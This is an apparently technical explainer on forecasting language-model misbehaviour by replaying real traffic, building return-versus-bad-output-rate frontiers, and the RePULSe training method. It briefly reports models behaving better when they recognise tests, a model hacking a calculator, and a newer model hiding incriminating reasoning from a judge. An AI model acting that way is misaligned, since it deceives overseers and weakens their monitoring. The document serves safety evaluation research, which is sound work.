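OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across three releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times as large. Many rates barely change between models, so assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 did about as well as the replay forecast. The replay forecast was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, which measures how probable a forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse.

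The replay forecast was better than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues emphasise this result because large changes matter most for release decisions. But a developer can't know in advance which rates will change, and choosing only these categories guarantees that a forecast of no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each.

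Replay predicted the direction of changes in disallowed content better than OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models failed. For changes of at least 1.5 times, replay was correct in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts were correct in 7. Over all 27 changes, replay was correct in 20 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts six weeks later, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the results, they also corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made the replay method compare less favorably.

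### What real traffic adds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates on its difficult prompts don't represent average production traffic. A random sample of conversations gives a representative error rate for the kind of traffic it covers.

Real conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real or as evaluations, it labelled as evaluations 5.4% of production conversations and at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of conventional tests. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations.

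Replays can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before release, though this is only one example and the failure was fairly common. A similar search of the GPT-5.4 traffic found no new type of misaligned behaviour. Assuming that the search would detect any type that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types, the researchers concluded with 95% confidence that none was more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies.

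Searching where users seem unhappy can be a more efficient way to discover failures. OpenAI has AI judges look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found these about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. However, the share of bad conversations found this way is not the rate in all traffic.

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these chats, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the average error for the six categories most closely connected to tool use was about 37 times that for the other categories.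 This is probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

### Replaying agents

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, are harder to replay. A coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

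The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A separate model compared real and simulated versions of the same session and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With the information, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. The rates of bad behaviour were also similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions.

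OpenAI has since used a simulation to help assess a release. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, according to the system card. If the judge relied on that reasoning, some of the reduction could be because failures became harder to detect.

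### What traffic records miss

The measured rates depend on the judge's accuracy. For extremism, false positives alone could account for all 4.6 flags per 100,000 replies. Close agreement between the forecasts and the measured rates shows that the replayed conversations resembled the real ones, but it doesn't show that the judge was right, because the same judge produced both figures.

The records also leave out much of the traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Someone trying to misuse a model might well use one of these.

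Even within the included traffic, the rate of bad outputs in a typical category varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions could explain some of this variation. Because of it, a forecast from old conversations can be wrong even if the new model behaves exactly as it did in the replay. The replay also covers only one reply, so it can't capture how users would react to the new model or what they would ask next. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

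OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. To measure rarer ones, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, which would be importance sampling applied to prompts. Replayed conversations could also serve as the test set for Jones and colleagues' method. A developer would estimate the bad-output probability for each conversation and extend the line fitted to the ten riskiest. The test queries would then come from nearly the same distribution as those in deployment.

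## How a frontier of return against bad-output rate is built and read

Most training methods have settings, such as the learning rate or the weight given to avoiding bad outputs. Changing them can move the trained model towards a higher return or fewer bad outputs. If researchers compared two methods at one setting each, the result could depend mainly on which settings they picked. They therefore train models with each method at many settings and compare the best tradeoffs each method reaches, which form its Pareto frontier.

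### From trained models to a frontier

Researchers estimate each trained model's return and bad-output rate on held-out prompts, which were not used in training. They plot each training setting as a point, usually averaged over several runs. Return is on the horizontal axis and bad-output rate is on the vertical axis, so the best results are in the lower right.

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. Dropping every dominated point and joining the rest gives the frontier. Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues (2024), in *Common pitfalls to avoid while using multiobjective optimization in machine learning*, recommend this filter because neural networks often end training at poor solutions.

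Suppose a method has produced five models.

| Model | Return | Bad-output rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.40% | stays |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.20% | stays |
| 3 | 1.85 | 0.25% | drops out (model 2 is better on both) |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.05% | stays |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.06% | drops out (model 4 is better on both) |

The frontier runs through models 1, 2 and 4, and which of them is best depends on how much harm a bad output does. Going from model 1 to model 2 lowers the return by 0.10 and avoids 2 bad outputs per 1,000, a loss of 50 reward units for each bad output avoided. Going from model 2 to model 4 lowers the return by 0.30 and avoids 1.5 per 1,000, a loss of 200 units for each. Model 2 is therefore best if a bad output does between 50 and 200 units of harm beyond what the return already includes.

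### What a line between two models means

A developer can reach the points between two models by tossing a coin for each query to decide which model answers. With models 2 and 4 and a fair coin, the bad-output rate is the average of the two rates, 0.125%. The return is at least the average of the two returns, 1.75, and usually a little more. To see why, let $m = w p_1 + (1-w) p_2$ be the mixed distribution for one prompt, where $w$ is the chance of using the first model. Its divergence from the original model $p_0$ is

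$$D_{\text{KL}}(m \,\|\, p_0) = w\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) + (1-w)\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_2 \,\|\, p_0) - J$$

where $J = w\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, m) + (1-w)\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_2 \,\|\, m)$ is never negative. The average reward is exactly the weighted average of the two models' rewards, so the return exceeds the weighted average of their returns by $\lambda J$. For a fair coin, $J$ is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With the coefficients that Zhao and colleagues use, the bonus is at most 0.14 for $\lambda = 0.2$ and 1.39 for $\lambda = 2$.

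A mixture of two models can beat a model that no single model dominates. For example, a sixth model with a return of 1.65 and a bad-output rate of 0.12% would pass the filter, because model 2 has a higher rate and model 4 has a lower return. But using model 2 for 47% of queries and model 4 for the rest also gives a rate of 0.12%, with a return of at least 1.74.

Some plots connect the points with steps instead of straight lines, as in Watanabe (2023), *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*. A stepped frontier shows only what each trained model achieves on its own, so it is more relevant if nobody plans to run two models side by side.

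When the bad-output rate is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the points reachable by randomly choosing between two models form a curve, and a straight line between the models understates the mixture's rate. For example, if one model fails once in 100 outputs and the other once in a million, choosing between them with a fair coin gives a failure rate of about 1 in 200. That is fifty times the rate at the midpoint of the straight line, which is 1 in 10,000.

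Logarithmic axes can also mislead readers about the shape of a frontier. Akhter and colleagues describe a study of physics simulations that reported non-convex stretches in its frontiers, where the curve seemed to bend the wrong way. The models were trained on weighted sums of the two objectives, which in general can't find such stretches, so the bends probably came from the logarithmic axes. Akhter and colleagues suggest trying several scales for display but judging the shape only on linear ones.

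### Reward, KL divergence or return

Return wasn't the first choice for measuring ordinary quality. Earlier studies plotted reward and KL divergence on separate axes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones and plotted the gold reward against the divergence from the starting model. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, with $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, they fitted the curve

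$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on, among other things, the size of the smaller reward model.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for a similar gain in reward, so the researchers warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimised.

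*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) made the reward–KL plot a way to compare training methods. It introduced DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, the researchers did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and evaluated the model every 100 steps. They plotted reward against KL divergence because a slightly higher reward may not be worth a much higher divergence. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

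Return combines reward and divergence into one number, so the other axis can show the bad-output rate. But return depends on the penalty coefficient, and changing the coefficient can change how the models rank. Suppose one model has a reward of 3.0 and a divergence of 2.0, and another has 2.0 and 0.5. With a coefficient of 0.2, their returns are 2.6 and 1.9. With a coefficient of 2, they are −1.0 and 1.0, so the second model ranks higher. If a paper also reports reward and divergence separately, readers can recalculate the return for any coefficient.

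Raw reward alone would hide how far the model has drifted, and return only partly solves this problem. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the smaller reward model's score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold reward, though they note that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A frontier based on the training reward could therefore improve while real quality stays the same. If the bad-output rate also comes from a threshold on that reward, both axes share the reward model's errors. Scoring the outputs with a second reward model or an independent judge would help detect this.

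### From harmlessness scores to bad-output rates

Plots of helpfulness against harmlessness are closer to plots of return against bad-output rate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many early models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, because they had been trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) plots the two qualities against each other during training. At the same level of helpfulness, models trained with an AI's judgements of harm were less harmful than models trained with human judgements.

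Both axes in that plot were Elo scores, chess-style ratings calculated from crowdworkers' choices between pairs of outputs. Like average reward, these scores hardly reflect rare failures, because one bad output in 10,000 makes a model lose at most one extra comparison in 10,000. The scores also depend on the crowdworkers' instructions. Bai and colleagues asked them to prefer the less evasive response when two were equally harmless, which narrowed the harmlessness gap between two of the models trained on human feedback.

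Zhao and colleagues instead plot the bad-output rate, with CVaR as an alternative. For CVaR, they chose the fraction of outputs so that its rewards were similar to those below their original threshold. The two versions therefore depend on nearly the same outputs, so their agreement is only weak additional evidence.

A straight line between two models is also less informative on a CVaR plot, because a mixture of the models can have a lower CVaR than the line shows. Suppose one model always scores 2.0 and another always scores 1.0, so their average CVaR is 1.5. If each model is used half the time, the worst 0.1% of outputs all score 1.0, so the mixture's CVaR is 1.0. In general, a mixture's CVaR is never above the weighted average of its models' CVaRs and can be well below it.

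The bad-output rate can be plotted on a linear axis, which shows how many failures a change would prevent, or on a logarithmic axis, which shows the factor by which it would reduce them. On a linear axis that runs up to 1%, rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million look almost the same. A logarithmic axis separates them but can't show a rate of zero for a model with no observed failures. It is better to plot that model at its upper confidence limit, clearly marked, than to leave it out or invent a small rate.

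### When frontiers cross

Suppose the frontier above belongs to method X, and method Y has produced three models of its own.

| Method X: return | Bad-output rate | Method Y: return | Bad-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.40% | 1.95 | 0.40% |
| 1.90 | 0.20% | 1.80 | 0.10% |
| 1.60 | 0.05% | 1.70 | 0.04% |

If straight lines connect each method's models, the frontiers cross at a rate of about 0.17% and a return of 1.83. X is the better choice for a developer who can accept a rate of 0.2%, and Y for one who needs 0.1%. Y therefore improves the frontier only below 0.17%. A developer can also combine the methods by using X's second model for two-thirds of queries and Y's second model for the rest. This gives a rate of 0.17% and a return of at least 1.87, which is higher than either method's return at the crossing.

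Frontiers may also cover different ranges of bad-output rates. Method Y has a model with a rate of 0.04%, and method X has none below 0.05%. Method X may be unable to reach lower rates, or the researchers may not have tried extreme enough settings.

Sometimes a paper compares one model from a new method with another method's whole curve. If the model lies beyond the curve, this shows an advantage only at that point, and the advantage may appear only because the other method was tested at too few settings nearby. If the model falls short of the curve, the new method may still do better at another setting. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers would need to vary the settings of both.

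The slope of a frontier can depend on the size of the network as well as on how much the goals conflict. In one of Akhter and colleagues' physics experiments, a small network gave a much sharper tradeoff between two objectives than a larger one. They conclude that a network with too little capacity can create a conflict that the problem itself doesn't have. So if a small language model loses a lot of return when its bad-output rate is reduced, a large one may not lose as much.

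### How noise improves a frontier

The examples so far have treated the points as exact. If each of the five models produced 10,000 independent outputs, model 2 had 20 bad ones and model 3 had 25. The difference of 5 has a standard error of about 6.7, so model 3 may have the lower true rate. Models 4 and 5 differ by only one bad output, so their order is also uncertain.

Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, describes three errors that such noise causes. A good model can be left off the frontier, a dominated model can stay on it, and a user can pick the wrong model from the frontier even if all the right ones are there. Noise also makes the frontier look too good, because models with lucky measurements are more likely to be kept on it than models with unlucky ones. In Branke's example, increasing the noise improved a standard score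 for the frontier from 12.7 to 7.1 (lower is better), although the underlying solutions were the same. When he instead used the true values of the solutions a user would have picked, the score worsened slightly, from 13.0 to 13.4.

The effect can be large for rare failures. Suppose 20 settings of a method all have the same return and a true bad-output rate of 0.1%, and researchers draw 10,000 outputs from each. There is a 75% chance that at least one setting will show 5 or fewer bad outputs, when 10 are expected. With only 4 settings, the chance is 24%. A method with more settings can therefore seem safer only because at least one of them is more likely to have a low count by chance.

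Trying more settings also gives a method a real advantage, since some may be better. Zhao and colleagues searched each method's settings in coarse steps of about a factor of three and typically trained three to five runs per setting. They also tried some values between those that had worked well, to fill out the frontiers. This is reasonable if every method gets similar treatment. If one method has many more settings than another, researchers can repeatedly draw equal numbers of settings from both and rebuild the frontiers each time.

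### Computing budgets and thresholds

A method can also look better because it used more computing power. Researchers can give the methods equal numbers of sampled outputs, equal numbers of training updates or equal computing time, and these choices can favour different methods. Zhao and colleagues' method needs about twice as much computation per update as the methods they compare it with. In their main plots they gave every method the same number of samples, so theirs made half as many updates. They also report a comparison with equal updates. The choice matters less if all the methods have nearly stopped improving, so a fair report should show how the frontiers change with longer training. It should also count the computation used to search for good settings.

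The definition of a bad output can also favour one method. Suppose method X produces 10 outputs with rewards below −7 and 60 below −5, while method Y produces 14 and 40 respectively. X looks safer with a threshold of −7, and Y with a threshold of −5. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing these counts can therefore decide which method looks safer, even unintentionally. Zhao and colleagues read outputs to find a sensible threshold, which is useful. It is safer to read outputs from the original model, fix the threshold before training, and also report results for a few other thresholds.

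### Testing the selected models again

The simplest remedy for lucky estimates is to choose the models with one set of outputs and measure them with another. The second set should come from new prompts, because a model may have done well on the first prompts by chance. Researchers should then show all the selected models, including any that are now dominated, since dropping those would select on noise again.

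*Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms* (2023) measures overestimation in medical prediction by comparing the frontier's quality on the original data with its quality on new data. A language model researcher could report the same gap.

Testing new outputs corrects only the error in measuring a particular model. If a setting looked good because one training run happened to turn out well, that model really is better than usual, and a second test will confirm it. That may be enough for a developer who wants to release the model. But to show that the method is better, researchers have to train new models at the selected settings with new seeds.

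Each point also needs a confidence interval on both axes. Zhao and colleagues use bootstrap intervals in their larger experiments because rates close to zero don't follow a normal distribution. Two 95% intervals form a rectangle that is only guaranteed to contain the true point 90% of the time, so guaranteeing 95% joint confidence requires a 97.5% interval on each axis.

A program can estimate how uncertain the whole frontier is by resampling the training runs and prompts, removing the dominated points and redrawing the line, a few thousand times over. Intervals around single points don't show this uncertainty. The more often model 3 is on the redrawn frontier, the less secure its removal was. Resampling doesn't remove the bias towards lucky points, so it can't replace fresh evaluation.

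### Frontiers from several seeds

Averaging each setting over its seeds before building the frontier, as Zhao and colleagues do, shows how good the settings are on average. An attainment surface instead shows how much whole frontiers vary. Researchers build a separate frontier $F_s$ for each of $S$ seeds and, for every point $y$ on the plot, calculate the share of seeds that do at least as well on both axes:

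$$\alpha(y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}\left[F_s \text{ matches or beats } y\right]$$

The boundary of the region where this share is at least 50% works like a median frontier. Suppose five seeds have lowest bad-output rates of 0.12%, 0.15%, 0.18%, 0.20% and 0.35% among their models with a return of at least 1.80. The median frontier at that return is 0.18%, and four of the five seeds reach a rate of 0.20% or lower. Watanabe provides software that draws the median with a band around it. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for language model designs, uses attainment surfaces to compare search methods.

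*Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) describes a statistical test for whether two methods' attainment functions differ. With five seeds per method, such a test could detect only large differences. Attainment surfaces also don't remove selection bias, because the models on each seed's frontier may have been selected for lucky estimates. Researchers should re-evaluate those models before drawing the surface.

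### Reducing a frontier to one number

Hypervolume summarises a frontier as a single number. With two axes, it is the area between the frontier and a reference point chosen to be worse than the models on both axes. Its main attraction, as *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) explains, is that a set of models that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume.

With a reference point at a return of 1.50 and a rate of 0.50%, method X has an area of 0.145, made up of three strips. For returns from 1.50 to 1.60, the lowest rate is 0.05%, so the first strip has an area of $0.10 \times 0.45 = 0.045$. The other two have areas of $0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.090$ and $0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.010$. The table shows how the comparison with method Y depends on the reference point and the scale. The logarithmic scale uses the base-10 logarithm of the rate.

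| Reference point | Scale for the rate | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50, 0.50% | linear | 0.145 | 0.147 |
| 1.50, 1.00% | linear | 0.395 | 0.372 |
| 1.67, 0.436% | linear | 0.058 | 0.051 |
| 1.50, 0.50% | logarithmic | 0.229 | 0.304 |

The third reference point follows a common rule, given in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026). The rule takes the worst value on each axis among all the non-dominated models and moves a tenth of the range beyond it. Here it excludes X's safest model, because that model's return of 1.60 is below the reference point's 1.67. *R2 v2* (2024) warns that close reference points can exclude models in this way, and that distant ones give more weight to the ends of the frontier.

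If one frontier is better everywhere, the plot already shows it. If the frontiers cross, either method can have the larger hypervolume, depending on the reference point and scale. Hypervolume is therefore most useful for summarising many similar comparisons, with both fixed in advance. For a single comparison, it is clearer to choose an acceptable bad-output rate before the experiment and report each method's return at that rate. At a bad-output rate of 0.1%, for example, method X reaches a return of at least 1.70 by mixing, and method Y reaches 1.80.

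## A controlled comparison: training on deliberately sampled bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely trains directly on rare bad outputs, because the model seldom produces them. Zhao and colleagues presented a possible remedy at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. Their method, RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences), trains a second language model to produce bad outputs, then trains the first model to make those outputs less likely. They compared the method's frontiers of return against bad-output rate with those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

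### Two terms in one update

At each step, RePULSe moves the parameters $\theta$ of the model in training in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]\Big]$$

The first term is REINFORCE, which uses the model's own outputs to raise the average reward. The second lowers the log-probability of outputs drawn from another distribution, $\sigma_\theta$, which makes bad outputs more likely to be sampled. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and setting it to zero leaves ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.003 to 1, and the best were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced the return too much, and lower ones did too little to reduce bad outputs.

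The distribution of bad outputs, called the target, is

$$\sigma_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This $\beta$ is a new setting, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) An output is common under the target if it has a low reward and the current model is reasonably likely to produce it. Because the target follows the current model, it shifts during training. Once one kind of failure has become rare, the others make up a larger share. In limited tests, a target based on the original model worked less well.

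The best values of $\beta$ were generally between 5 and 30, and lower for a reward model with a wider range of scores. These values strongly favour the lowest scores. With $\beta = 5$, if one output scores 2 points below another, its relative weight is multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a target that keeps only outputs below a reward threshold, but it did worse. They suspect that the exponential form helps because it always directs the second model towards lower rewards. A threshold target gives the model nothing to learn from when none of its outputs score below the threshold.

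### One training step

Each step uses outputs from both models:

1. The second model, $q$, writes several outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores these outputs, and the program calculates a weight for each one.
3. The program uses the weighted outputs to train $q$ to imitate the target more closely.
4. The model in training, $p_\theta$, writes its own outputs for the same prompts, and the reward model scores them.
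5. The program updates $p_\theta$, using its own outputs for the REINFORCE term and the weighted outputs from $q$ for the other term.

The weights in the second step correct for the difference between $q$ and the target, as in importance sampling. For $K$ outputs to one prompt, they are

$$\tilde{w}_i = \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y_i)}}{q(y_i \mid x)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tilde{w}_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \tilde{w}_j}$$

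Dividing by the sum means we don't need to know $Z(x)$, but it slightly biases the estimate. Suppose we sample three outputs from $q$ for a harmful request.

| Output | Reward | $p_\theta / q$ | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 2 | Weight, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 5 | 69% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| Rude answer | −1 | 0.05 | 14% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| Dangerous answer | −4 | 0.003 | 17% | 95% | over 99.99% |

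With $\beta = 1$, most of the downward push would fall on the refusal, because the model being trained produces it so often. With $\beta = 5$, nearly all of the push falls on the dangerous answer.

The weights for each prompt always add up to 1, so the total push doesn't fade as failures become rarer. The tabular model from earlier, with one adjustable logit per output, shows how much this can matter. There, the second term pushes on an output's logit with strength

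$$-\alpha\left(\sigma_\theta(y \mid x) - p_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

In an example with one good output and one bad output, a reward gap of 9, and a bad-output probability of 1 in 10,000, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes against the bad output with a strength of about 0.0009. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, the target consists almost entirely of the bad output, so RePULSe adds a push of about 0.1. When the bad output's probability is one in a million, the ordinary push is a hundred times weaker, but the added push is still about 0.1. Each tenfold reduction in that probability then takes about 11.5 units of training time, compared with hundreds or thousands under ordinary training.

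This calculation assumes perfect samples from the target. It also shows a possible drawback, since the same total push falls on acceptable outputs if $q$ finds no bad ones for a prompt. The sample outputs that Zhao and colleagues print from their second models tend towards nonsense on harmless prompts. Making nonsense less likely is useful, but it isn't the same as preventing serious failures.

### Why the second term is so simple

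Zhao and colleagues first tried using REINFORCE on the bad outputs too, with the average reward of those outputs as the baseline. The model soon learned to produce outputs that were bad but not the worst. For example, if three bad outputs score −8, −6 and −4, the average is −6, so training makes the output that scores −4 more likely. Lowering the log-probability of all the sampled outputs avoids this problem.

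Another option was unlikelihood training, an existing method for reducing the probability of unwanted tokens. It scales the update for each unwanted token by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the update is about a thousand times weaker when $p$ is 1 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues expected the method to work poorly on failures that were already rare, but they didn't test it.

### Training the second model

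The second model should find as many kinds of bad output as possible. Zhao and colleagues therefore train it to reduce $D_{\text{KL}}(\sigma_\theta \,\|\, q)$, which is large whenever $q$ gives too little probability to outputs that are common under the target. The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \sigma_\theta)$, can be fairly small even if $q$ has learned only one kind of bad output.

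The training loss comes from the group's earlier work on sequential Monte Carlo, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models* (2024), where a separate twist function judged partial outputs. RePULSe instead derives the twist from the two language models:

$$\log \psi_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This saves computation, because generating the bad outputs requires running only $q$. Calculating the weights then takes one forward pass of $p_\theta$ over each finished output.

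The update for $q$ has two parts. One makes the tokens of heavily weighted outputs more likely. The other is zero on average, but it prevents a feedback loop. Suppose $q$ produces the same output five times for one prompt. The first part alone would make $q$ repeat that output even more often, but the second part cancels it, so $q$ doesn't change. A version without the second part did about as well in the two-token experiment but worse with longer outputs.

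### Results with two tokens

The experiment with two-token continuations of "This man is a" shows most clearly what happens to rare failures, because its bad-output probabilities are exact. A toxicity classifier served as the reward model.

REINFORCE and PPO quickly reduced the probability of bad outputs, but then made little further progress. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower. Average reward, measured on 500 outputs at a time, was almost the same for all the methods. The theory predicts this pattern.

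The text was poor despite the equal reward. Without a KL penalty, typical outputs near the end of training included "member member" and "contributor contributor", which the classifier evidently scored well. The second model wrote outputs such as "member ass". The list of bad words includes "asshole" but not "ass", so some of the second model's typical outputs by then would not have counted as bad.

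Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a KL penalty coefficient of 10. The outputs became much more varied and included "good man" and "college professor". This time they compared RePULSe with a version of REINFORCE that penalises low rewards more heavily. At similar returns, RePULSe had lower bad-output probabilities, averaged over three training runs per setting. Coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty.

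### Two larger comparisons

The main experiments used many prompts, longer outputs and general-purpose reward models.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum output length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL penalty coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Bad if the reward is below | −5 | −7 |
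| Test prompts | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Outputs per test prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

In both cases, the training set had 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with four alternatives. Two were standard REINFORCE and PPO. The third was REINFORCE with a transformed reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

With $c = 3$ and $\beta = 0.3$, a reward of 2 becomes 0.35, and a reward of −7 becomes −31.5. The gap between them grows from 9 to about 32, so a bad output has more effect when it appears in a batch, but it doesn't appear any more often.

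The fourth alternative was an ablation, a version of RePULSe without the second model. It drew the outputs for both terms from the model being trained. This design makes it possible to separate the effect of the second term from the effect of finding more bad outputs.

The separation matters because, in theory, the second term is just another reward transformation. Zhao and colleagues show that, on average, it has the same effect as replacing the reward with

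$$r(x,y) - \frac{\alpha}{Z(x)}\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

Unlike the constant $c$, the factor $\alpha/Z(x)$ varies by prompt and changes during training. In the threshold version of the target, $Z(x)$ is the probability of a bad output, so each bad output loses $\alpha/P_{\text{bad}}(x)$ points of reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a probability of 1 in 10,000, the loss is 1,000 points. The penalty per bad output grows as bad outputs become rarer, so the expected penalty on each prompt stays at $\alpha$.

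The ablation has this growing penalty on average, but it rarely samples a bad output to penalize. If a model fails once in 1,000 outputs, five outputs to one prompt have only a 0.5% chance of including a failure. The rest of the time, the penalty falls on acceptable outputs. If their rewards were 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5, and $\beta$ were 5, the output that scored 1.0 would get 92% of the penalty.

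### What the frontiers showed

In the main comparison, every method drew the same number of outputs. RePULSe also needs outputs from its second model, so it trained for two passes through the prompts, while the alternatives trained for four.

In the smaller setting, RePULSe improved the frontier only at low bad-output rates. In the larger setting, Zhao and colleagues report a general improvement, with RePULSe reaching combinations of return and bad-output rate that neither the reward transformations nor the ablation matched. The advantage over the ablation is the best evidence that the second model itself helps.

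When all methods made the same number of updates, RePULSe's advantage was larger in both settings. This comparison ignores the compute used by the second model, so it measures how useful each update is rather than what a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute.

Using CVaR instead of the bad-output rate led to similar conclusions, though in the smaller setting RePULSe improved the frontier only at higher values of $\beta$. In that setting, CVaR was calculated from only about five outputs per training run. RePULSe also seemed to make models more resistant to adversarially optimised prompts, but that test used only ten prompts.

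The main plots rest on more data. Each point in the smaller setting combines 500,000 outputs from ten training runs, and each point in the larger setting combines 50,000 from five. Even if none of these outputs were bad, the rule of three would give upper limits on the bad-output rate of about 6 in a million for the smaller setting and 6 in 100,000 for the larger. Correlation between outputs to the same prompt would raise both limits. Zhao and colleagues motivate their work with failures that occur once in a million outputs, but tests of this size can't show that a method gets below that rate.

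Changing $\alpha$ gradually during training made little difference, because the result depended almost entirely on its final value. Changing $\beta$ gradually didn't help either, nor did adding a reward transformation to RePULSe. Surprisingly, when a transformation was used as an alternative to RePULSe in the smaller setting, penalising every reward below −3 reduced outputs with rewards below −5 more effectively than penalising only those below −5. (The paper omits the minus signs here.) Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model generalised from outputs with rewards between −5 and −3, which are more common.

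### One reward model in four roles

In the two larger settings, the same reward model provides the training reward and guides the second model towards bad outputs. It also provides the reward part of return and defines which outputs are bad, so its mistakes affect both the training and the evaluation of its results.

If the reward model gives a high score to some subtly harmful advice, the second model isn't trained to look for that advice, REINFORCE may make it more common, and the test counts it as good. A model's position on the frontier could therefore improve while the model becomes more harmful.

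*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges used as rewards, describes a way to check for this. Two other judges score the outputs produced during training but do not affect the reward. The study then tracks the gate-pass rate, which is the share of harmful responses that the training judge confidently misses, and the passed-harm rate, which is the number of those misses divided by the number of all responses to harmful prompts.

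Here is an invented example with 1,000 responses to harmful prompts. The training judge catches every harmful response except those it confidently misses.

| | Harmful | Caught by the training judge | Missed | Gate-pass rate | Passed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
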